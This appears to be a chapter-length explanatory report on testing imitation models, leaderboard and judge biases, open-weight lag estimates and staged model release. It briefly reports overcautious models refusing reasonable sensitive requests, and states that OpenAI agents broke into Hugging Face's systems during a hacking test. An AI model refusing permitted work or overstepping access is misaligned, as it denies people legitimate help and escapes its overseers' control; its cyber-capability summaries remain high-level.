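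A copy can also exaggerate the original's tendencies. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT also tended to avoid producing offensive text. Wang and colleagues used prompts designed to draw out hateful statements and got toxic answers from ChatGPT 27.7 per cent of the time, but from the 13-billion-parameter Tülu only 0.1 per cent. They suspect that Tülu had learned to refuse anything remotely sensitive. Such a model might pass a safety test while refusing many reasonable requests, so a comparison should also count unnecessary refusals.

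### Blind voting

Chatbot Arena, which LMSYS opened in April 2023, tests models on whatever the public wants to ask. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the names only after the vote. Since visitors keep bringing new requests, developers can't simply train on a fixed list of questions. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024.

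The site turns these votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from pairwise results. If models A and B have ratings a and b, then

probability that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((b − a) ÷ 400))

A lead of 100 points gives A a 64 per cent chance of winning a vote, and a lead of 17 points gives it 52 per cent. A program finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. Two models can therefore have comparable ratings without ever having met, as long as they have faced some of the same opponents. (Chiang and colleagues write the formula with e in place of 10 and without the 400, which changes only the scale.)

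If a copy's rating is close to the original's, voters like its answers about as much. But if most requests are easy enough for both models, the votes will split almost evenly even if the two differ greatly on hard ones. The conversations in the 2024 data were also short, averaging 1.3 exchanges. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, not how well a model performs in long tasks with real consequences. That may be too dismissive, since Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between voters and experts, but the warning about long tasks is fair.

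*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found problems with the way the Arena was run. A few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Even when the versions are equally good, the best of several scores tends to be too high, because chance has probably raised it. To demonstrate this, the team secretly entered the same model twice. One entry was rated 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of about 20 points. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical entries would on average score about 20 points too high. The paper also simulated the advantage for versions that really differ, but its results are inconsistent, with about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

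Companies whose models appeared more often also collected more of the public's requests, which they could use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about 20 per cent of the data, while 83 open-weight models shared 30 per cent. In one experiment, the team raised the proportion of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70 per cent. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena requests, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. A copy tuned in this way could match the original on the Arena but fall short of it elsewhere. Several members of the team work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, as they disclose, but the experiment with identical entries is convincing regardless of who ran it.

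Voters' standards also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million Arena votes on models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For 14 pairs of models with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. Repeat voters became harsher, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. Among votes that picked a winner, however, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Testers should therefore have people compare a copy with the original side by side, because the original's ratings from a year ago came from more lenient voters.

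### Models as judges

Using a model as the judge is much cheaper than paying people, but it introduces biases. GPT-4 favoured the answer it was shown first and rated its own answers higher than people did. In direct comparisons on the Vicuna questions, Dettmers and colleagues calculated a rating of 1,348 for GPT-4 when it was the judge and 1,176 when people were.

The preference for long answers was also strong. Across Wang and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models, GPT-4's verdicts correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in an answer. Better answers may also be fuller, so this does not prove that GPT-4 judged by length alone. But in one case GPT-4 preferred the smallest Tülu to a 65-billion-parameter model trained only on human-written data, while 18 expert raters found more of the larger model's answers acceptable.

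These biases matter especially for imitation models, which learn the length, layout and tone of their teacher's answers. If the judge is the teacher or a closely related model, it is likely to favour the copy's answers because they resemble its own.

People are not a dependable standard either. Dettmers and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.42 among human raters and 0.25 between GPT-4 and the human majority. The human raters also ranked the smallest Guanaco, with 7 billion weights, third of eight models and well above ChatGPT, while GPT-4 ranked it last. With this much disagreement, 80 questions and a few raters per answer cannot establish that a copy is as good as the original.

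### Stronger base models and reasoning traces

The False Promise study used base models that are very weak by current standards, and its training data contained ChatGPT's finished answers without the reasoning behind them. Imitators in 2025 had better base models, could train on full reasoning traces, and got much closer to their teachers in some subjects.

DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is the best-known case. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME mathematics competition and 71.5 per cent on the PhD-level science questions. The distilled model closed about 86 per cent of the gap between Qwen's instruction-tuned version and R1 in mathematics, and about 58 per cent in science. These shares are approximate, because DeepSeek started from Qwen's base model rather than the instruction-tuned version, and the AIME problems had been public for months before that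 base model came out. Still, the result differs greatly from the 2023 finding that imitation closed little or none of the gap.

It fits better with that study's other finding, that imitation worked for specific tasks. DeepSeek's examples included a lot of mathematics, where the copy came closest to the original. Traces also give a student model more to learn from than answers alone, because they show the method, including how to check a step and start again. Science questions depend more on facts, which fine-tuning adds slowly and at some risk to the model's existing knowledge.

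The 2023 conclusion about base models has held up better, since the s1 project's 1,000 traces seem mostly to have drawn out an ability that Qwen already had. The advice to improve the base model first was therefore sound, but it is less reassuring to proprietary developers than it was in 2023, because other companies now publish strong base models that anyone can use.

Distilled reasoning models have mostly been tested on mathematics, programming and science, the subjects their training traces cover. These tests provide little evidence about whether such a model matches its teacher in obscure factual knowledge, less common languages or tasks that take hours. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the False Promise experiment with a current base model and reasoning traces, then test the resulting model on skills outside the training data.

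### A test procedure

A tester should first decide which uses the copy has to match and record the exact version of the original. Providers sometimes change a model without changing its name, and Chen and colleagues cite research showing that the model behind ChatGPT behaved differently in June 2023 than in March. Both models need the correct chat format, the same tools and the same room for reasoning. Blind preference votes are useful for judging tone and clarity, but they cannot replace these four steps:

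1. **Held-out tasks.** Write new questions, or collect ones that appeared after both models' training, and keep them private. Include skills that are missing from the copy's training data, since that is where the 2023 imitations failed. Use enough questions to detect the difference that matters. The margin of error on a percentage score is at most about 100 ÷ √n points for n questions, or 11 points for 80 questions and 3 for 1,000. The provider of a proprietary original can see every question sent to it, so a set is fully private only until its first use.

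2. **Factual checks.** Ask short questions with known answers, ranging from common knowledge to obscure details. Guanaco could name the capital of Zambia but confidently gave the wrong singer for an old song. Count correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of ignorance separately, because a copy that guesses can get as many right as one that admits doubt while misleading its users far more often. For longer answers, have someone who knows the subject check each claim against a source without knowing which model wrote it.

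3. **Long tasks.** Give both models work that takes many steps, such as fixing a fault in a large program, and judge the final result. Small differences grow over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability p and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, a model finishes a 50-step task 61 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent, it finishes only 22 per cent of the time. Real models can notice and correct some mistakes, so the calculation exaggerates the difference, but a test of single steps would barely show it. Repeat each task several times, since the same model may succeed once and fail the next time.

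4. **Comparison with the base model.** Run the copy's base model through the same tests, with a few worked examples in each prompt so that it doesn't fail merely because of the format. Then calculate the share of the gap closed for each skill separately. Where the base model is already close to the original, report the three scores instead, because dividing by a small gap turns chance differences into large percentages. If the copy does well but has closed little of the gap, most of its ability came from the base model, and blocking its makers' access to the original would have made little difference.

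## Estimating how long a capability stays exclusive

A developer that keeps a model's weights private has the model's abilities to itself until someone else trains one that is as good. Rival companies have sometimes done this within months. The public gets access to the weights of a comparable model only when a developer publishes them, and volunteers can't train one from scratch until they can afford to. These waits can differ by years, so an estimate of how long a capability stays exclusive only makes sense for a particular group of outsiders.

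### How GPT-3's abilities spread

The best-documented case is GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020. Ben Cottier traced the spread of similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He counted a model as similar if it predicted text, used all its weights for every token, and took at least 10²³ calculations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total.

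By December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3, Google's London laboratory DeepMind had a better model, Gopher. It did not publish Gopher for another year, so OpenAI's lead over DeepMind looked much longer than it was. In May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3's publication, Meta completed the first successful replication of GPT-3, OPT-175B, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. That summer, the research collaboration BigScience released BLOOM, which anyone could download. As late as November 2022, Cottier was 90 per cent confident that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better than GPT-3.

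His cost estimates, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets, show how much cheaper the second attempt was:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| All computing, including experiments | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Computing power was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3. Cottier estimated that a typical project spent 16 times as much on it as on salaries. Data was a minor expense, since gathering GPT-3's raw text would have cost roughly $660,000. The second biggest obstacle was finding skilled people, because a team needed at least two years of combined experience in training models with billions of weights. Money could partly make up for skill, since a team that could afford failed runs needed less expertise. Only the top three to seven AI laboratories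 could have replicated GPT-3 with about $2 million for computing, but about four people with the minimum experience could have done it with $10 million.

Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they didn't realize how useful a much larger language model would be until OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper. He thinks another developer would have made the same discovery about six months later if OpenAI hadn't published, though he gives a range of one to 18 months. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up its imitators, ahead of donated computing and free training software. This is a problem for developers that rely on secrecy, because even if they hide their methods, they can hardly sell a capability without revealing that it exists.

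However, a developer can delay announcing a new model. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine. He believes both delays significantly slowed the spread of these capabilities, but he did not calculate by how much.

### EleutherAI

Volunteers also tried to reproduce GPT-3. EleutherAI, a group that formed on Discord in July 2020, published a large training dataset called the Pile, then two models trained on it. GPT-J, released in June 2021, had 6 billion weights and was trained on chips that Google lent. GPT-NeoX-20B, released in February 2022, had 20 billion weights and was trained on chips from the cloud company CoreWeave.

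A standard approximation shows how far this was from GPT-3:

calculations to train ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training GPT-NeoX-20B on about 470 billion tokens took about 5.6 × 10²² calculations, under a fifth of GPT-3's total. Cottier classed the project as a replication attempt that had not succeeded. He was 85 per cent confident that every similar model made public by then had come from a specialist machine-learning company with over $10 million, or from a partnership with one. EleutherAI had the data, the code and enough skill to train a model of 20 billion weights, but it could not get several times as many chips through donations.

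### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Volunteers' prospects improve with time because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer calculations. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, then

cost after t years = original cost ÷ gᵗ

A hypothetical training run costs $100 million today. The table shows what reaching the same capability would cost later, and how long a group with $1 million would have to wait to afford it.

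| Yearly efficiency gain | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | $56 million | $31 million | 7.8 |
| 3-fold | $33 million | $11 million | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | $17 million | $2.8 million | 2.6 |
| 16-fold | $6.3 million | $390,000 | 1.7 |

The 3-fold rate goes back to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues studied models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a yearly gain of 2.8-fold, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), by Ho and a different group of colleagues, put many tests on one scale and found somewhat faster progress, so a 6-fold gain is plausible for recent years.

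The same month, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, estimated a far higher efficiency gain of 16 to 60 times a year. He based this on models from 2023 to 2025 that matched an existing level of capability with the least computing so far, and warned that his quick analysis might contain major mistakes. The estimates differ partly because Ho's 2024 paper was about pretraining, while Scher's figure includes fine-tuning and any help that later developers got from stronger models' outputs. Developers trying to catch up do get that help, so Scher's figure may be closer to their experience, but it is too uncertain to plan around.

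The formula covers only the final training run, and GPT-3's total computing cost was about four times that of its final run. It also assumes that outsiders know the better methods, some of which developers keep secret. But it leaves out the falling price of computation, which makes reproduction cheaper. OPT-175B's final run cost a seventh as much as GPT-3's, mostly because chips had become cheaper for the same amount of work. Cottier calculates that a better balance of model size and data, which DeepMind published in 2022, would have cut the cost by another factor of three.

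At 3-fold to 6-fold gains, a group with $1 million would be two and a half to four years behind. The public now gets comparable open-weight models within months, though, because some well-funded companies train models close to the frontier and then give the weights away. Falling costs alone would not make the wait that short.

### How researchers measure the lag

The usual way to measure the open-closed lag is to take an open-weight model's score and find when proprietary models were last at that level. The result depends on what counts as the same level and which day the count begins.

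Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a simple version of this estimate. He counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first matched or beat an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337 on a composite index from the company Artificial Analysis, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before that release. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day each day until the next strong open-weight release, and then drops.

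Epoch AI averaged over this rise and fall. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model so far on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. It then found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. To test significance, Epoch randomly resampled its test scores many times and recalculated the index each time. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these recalculations, Epoch treated it as having caught up. The average lag was four months. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag was six months.

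Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released on 27 January 2026 with a score of 148.2, shows why the rule matters. The best score was 147.4 until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0. On the strict rule, Kimi K2.5 was therefore 174 days behind. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap heavily, so the lenient rule probably counts the models as level. No model clearly surpassed GPT-5 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so the lag would fall to about 71 days. The lenient rule also favours models with few test results, because a more uncertain score is more likely to come out ahead by chance.

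Epoch AI also measured an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, with a 90 per cent range of 7 to 11. For January 2023 to October 2025, it had found an average lag of three months and a gap of around 7 points. The later period covers only five months and a handful of open-weight releases, so the change from three to four months is weak evidence that the lag grew.

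### Estimates for 2026

Government testers have found longer lags than Epoch. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI used nine tests in cyber skills (finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems), software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It combined the results with a method from exam research, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ:

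probability of solving the task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A program finds the values that best fit all the results, so solving a hard task raises a model's score more than solving one that nearly every model solves. On CAISI's published scale, every additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so if DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the time.

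In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in cyber skills alone, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The institute gave models 70 short tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded beginner to those requiring an expert with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did about as well as the best proprietary models of four months earlier. The institute also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

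The headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, the other model in the study. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the network attack, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then, so DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on that test.

AISI warns against using the result to draw conclusions about other skills or to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump in cyber skills that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry later made a separate estimate from Epoch's cyber tests, with the newer GLM-5.3 as the leading open-weight model.

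Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of tasks they can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, and found that open models lagged proprietary ones by about 4.4 months. The task length of proprietary models doubled every 5.5 months in this data, so they could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could (2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5)).

| Estimate | Model or period | What it measures | Lag in months |
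|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General ability | 4, or 6 on the strict rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability, including unpublished tests | 8 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber skills | 6 to 7 |
| Mozilla | To September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 2 at release, 3 by 3 December |

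### Why the estimates differ

Several of these differences come from the tests rather than the models. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a clear example because so many people tested it. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model was about as good as proprietary models from two months earlier. It was five months behind on the British institute's short tasks and eight months behind on CAISI's tests.

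The individual scores suggest why. In one mathematics competition, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, a private test CAISI built in which models rewrite a program in another language, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. On partly secret abstract reasoning puzzles, they scored 46 and 79 per cent. Developers can train a model towards public tests, sometimes unintentionally, and many public tests are now too easy to show much difference between leading models. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked those on which DeepSeek did worst. Epoch AI agrees that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and gives this as one reason its own figure may be too low.

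Skills also spread at different speeds. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in judging photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, where the best score rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, however, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

An average score can hide a model's failure to achieve the most serious outcome. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a test in which models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24. But it never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code one likes on the victim's machine, which the strongest proprietary models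 achieved for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best proprietary models. Only reliable success at that attack was therefore still exclusive to proprietary models.

Poor testing can make an open-weight model look further behind than it is. Researchers often run these models through outside hosting companies, whose settings may lower the quality of the answers. To rule this out, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud machines with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce one of the company's published scores. The British institute did not try to get the best performance from the open-weight models it tested, and says its setup probably underestimates them slightly.

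Unreleased proprietary models bias the figures in the other direction. Raschka and Epoch count from models that outsiders could use or test, but a laboratory may have had the same ability in private for months, as DeepMind did with Gopher. A company measuring its lead over imitators should count from the day it first had the capability. But someone planning to fix software flaws before attackers get a strong model can count only from when defenders got access, which may leave much less time.

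For that kind of planning, the low end of the estimates is safer, and it should come from tests of the skill in question. Even a good estimate describes only past releases, and one company's decision to publish a strong model early, or to stop publishing, could change the next lag by months.

### Who trains the strongest open-weight models

Every open-weight model in the table above came from a company. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu are Chinese, and in November 2025 CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. The best American open-weight model in early December 2026 was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka places about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. In 2022 Cottier gave a 70 per cent chance that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would publish less about their language models. That has largely happened, but he was writing about the three leading developers,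 and the companies closest behind them now supply the public with models instead. OpenAI did release an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, but it scored 9 points lower on Epoch's index than GPT-5, which came out two days later.

Governments and competitors can affect these companies' progress. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese models' lag could grow to as much as nine months. It cites tighter American rules on renting advanced chips in Asia, which have reportedly delayed Zhipu's releases, and proprietary developers' new defences against distillation. Kimi K3.1 Pro's short lag in November does not yet support this projection, at least on general tests.

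It is also hard to tell from a lag on tests when an open-weight model becomes useful. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, despite the excitement about it. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast.

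### Fully open models and training over the internet

Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI. A few non-commercial projects publish everything. The table compares the scale of some of these projects with that of Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5. The figures for those two models are Epoch AI's estimates, and Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. The other figures use the approximation above.

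| Model | Released | Calculations to train | Compared with Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion weights | November 2024 | 6 × 10²² | 1% |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 4.8 × 10²³ | 8% |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion | November 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 19% |
| Apertus, 70 billion | September 2025 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 109% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1,138% |

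The Allen Institute for AI reported in March 2025 that its OLMo 2 model with 32 billion weights was the first fully open model to beat GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, two of OpenAI's cheaper models, on a set of common tests. GPT-4o mini had come out eight months earlier. Olmo 3 performed nearly as well as a Qwen model of the same size that had trained on about six times as much text. The institute is a well-funded non-profit, to which the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia together pledged $152 million in 2025.

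Apertus is the more surprising row. Its Swiss makers trained it on a public supercomputer, using slightly more computing than Moonshot did for Kimi K2.5, yet it is not among the leading open-weight models. One reason is that Kimi K2.5 is a mixture of experts, a design that gets better performance from the same amount of computing. Apertus's makers also left out text whose owners had objected to its use in AI training. The rest of the gap probably comes from the reinforcement learning and accumulated experience that companies put into their models, which a grant of computer time doesn't provide.

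Groups without a supercomputer have tried to pool chips in different places. Ordinary training makes this impractical because the chips must exchange results after every step, which requires links far faster than an internet connection. For its INTELLECT-1 model, the American company Prime Intellect had each site train its own copy for about 100 steps. The sites then shared only the overall change in the weights, at 8 bits per number, and averaged it. This cut the traffic about 400-fold and let sites on three continents train one model.

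Prime Intellect built its next models on other companies' pretrained models. For INTELLECT-2, in May 2025, it applied reinforcement learning over the internet to Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Reinforcement learning suits scattered machines because most of the work is generating attempts at problems, which each machine can do alone. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, in November 2025, in a single cluster, starting from Zhipu's published base model. Covenant-72B was again pretrained over the internet, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. Its training took about one and a half times as many calculations as GPT-3's, so a loose network of participants had matched the scale that EleutherAI could not reach, almost six years after OpenAI did.

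The participants in these projects contributed servers full of data-centre chips, not home computers. Training over the internet makes a large run harder to spot because the chips don't have to be in one large building, but it doesn't reduce the number of chips needed, and slow connections usually leave them idle some of the time. A limit on who can buy advanced chips would therefore still affect such a project, while a rule that applied only to single data centres above a certain size could miss it.

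## Choosing how to release a model

A developer that expects others to match its model within months still has to decide who may use the model until then, and in what form. It can keep the model inside the company, publish the weights, or do something in between. In general, the more people a release reaches, the less the developer can do if it later regrets the decision.

### Five forms of release

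The table starts with the form that is easiest to reverse.

| Form of release | What the developer can change afterwards | What it can watch | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The model, its safeguards and who may use it | All use, if it keeps records | The whole model |
| Access for vetted users | The same | Requests and answers from people it has identified | One user's access or everyone's |
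| Public API | The same, plus prices and limits on use | Requests and answers, from accounts whose owners may have lied about who they are | Any account or the whole service, but not answers that users have saved |
| Weights for approved researchers | The terms for future recipients | Whatever recipients report | Permission to use the weights, but not the copies |
| Open weights | Later versions only | Public discussion, and use on hosting services that agree to help | The official download, but not the copies |

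A developer gives up most of its control over a model when it shares the weights, even with approved researchers, but it may keep a little. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that companies that host open-weight models for customers know which models they are running, so a developer could ask them to watch for misuse. That doesn't help with people who run the model on their own computers.

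Keeping the weights private doesn't remove every risk. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a test of hacking skills that OpenAI had not released outside the company.

A developer can publish the weights of a hosted model at any time, but it can't undo that. If it is unsure how dangerous a model is, waiting keeps both choices open but delays the benefits. This is the reasoning behind staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step and studies the effects before each new step. This works only if the weights stay private in the meantime. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stability AI, which first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, only for someone to leak the weights 12 days later, before the company had published them.

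### GPT-2

The best-documented staged release is OpenAI's 2019 release of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. GPT-2 only continued text, but unlike earlier models it could keep a passage coherent for several paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI announced that it would withhold the full 1.5-billion-weight model because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce spam and abuse. It called the decision an experiment and was "not sure that it is the right decision today". OpenAI knew that some researchers could reproduce the model, but it wanted to limit how many groups could do so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences.

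| Month in 2019 | Weights released | Released or shared alongside |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes, to help others build detectors; larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A first report and a template for model-sharing agreements |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector |

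OpenAI's early posts give slightly lower sizes for the first three models. Larger models wrote coherent text more reliably, so OpenAI used what it learned from each size to decide about releasing the next. In May it also considered how soon others would publish something similar, how much human help the model needed to write convincing text, and how many people wanted to use it for good purposes.

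Four universities and research institutes studied the larger models before their release. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) summarises the agreement for such partners. Partners could not pass the model on or use it commercially, had to report every four weeks, and had to submit papers to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher. OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds. Some partners may have received no weights, because OpenAI could also offer them a secure interface to a model on its own machines.

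Others soon began to copy GPT-2. In June Connor Leahy, a student in Munich who later co-founded EleutherAI, announced that he had trained a model as large as the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it. He had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but his model was much worse. In an *Addendum* to his announcement, he reported perplexities of 44, 109 and 202 on three standard texts, compared with 19, 9 and 37 for GPT-2 (lower is better). He suspected that his model wrote worse than the smallest GPT-2, which was already public. He blamed differences in the training settings, some of which OpenAI had not disclosed. After talking to other researchers he kept the model private, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better one.

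By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-size model. Later that month, two master's students at Brown University, who had never worked on language models before, published one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google donated, and report perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most tests. They avoided Leahy's problem by adapting the code and settings of Grover, a news-writing model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Grover's developers had withheld their largest models but shared code that supplied much of what OpenAI had left out. Keeping methods secret therefore achieves little if another developer publishes equivalent ones.

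The public had a full-size copy six months after the announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released the original. In November, OpenAI gave several findings from the nine months:

- In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.07 for the 355-million one.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies.
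- OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, which OpenAI thought too low for a detector used on its own.
- OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no strong evidence that anyone had done it.

Solaiman and colleagues concluded that withholding the model was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could replicate it. They expected that the delay had mainly affected attackers with low or moderate skill. They also recommended better communication between developers, because OpenAI had not known how close others were and mostly could not find out.

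It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI monitored public forums, where it could not expect to see governments or sophisticated criminals, and there was no comparison case in which GPT-2 was released without delay. The model may also not have been good enough to be worth misusing. The announcement itself may have increased interest in misuse. Solaiman and colleagues report that forum discussion of misuse had declined by mid-May, and they attribute the earlier interest to press coverage of the announcement. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI at the time for hinting at dangers without backing up the claims.

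Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry body to which OpenAI belonged, told MIT Technology Review that the experiment had usefully shown how many details developers have to get right when making decisions about publication. Vanya Cohen, one of the two Brown students, replied that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. The experiment was probably most useful as practice, since it left later developers with a worked example, a model contract and a list of questions to ask.

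The Cornell figures also show a weakness of releasing a model in stages. OpenAI was more inclined to publish the full model because its text was only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter model, which OpenAI itself had published three months earlier. A developer that compares each release only with the previous one can end up publishing a model that it would have refused to release all at once.

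### LLaMA

Meta tried a different kind of partial release in February 2023, when it gave the LLaMA weights only to researchers it had approved. The weights were on 4chan within a week. CyberScoop reported that someone had asked Meta, on the model's GitHub page, to include a link to the leaked files in the official instructions.

On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the files, and on 20 March it sent GitHub a copyright notice about a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. Both sites complied. But the files were also spreading through BitTorrent, which passes data directly between users' computers, so no central operator could take them down.

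The leak was likely from the start, because vetting has to succeed with every recipient. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of leaking the weights, then

probability of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each recipient independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a model, the chance of a leak is 4 per cent with four recipients, 63 per cent with 100 and 99 per cent with 500. The 1 per cent figure is illustrative, but the calculation helps explain why OpenAI's four partners could keep GPT-2 private while Meta's much larger programme had a leak within days. Solaiman and colleagues warned in 2019 that every extra partner makes a premature release more likely.

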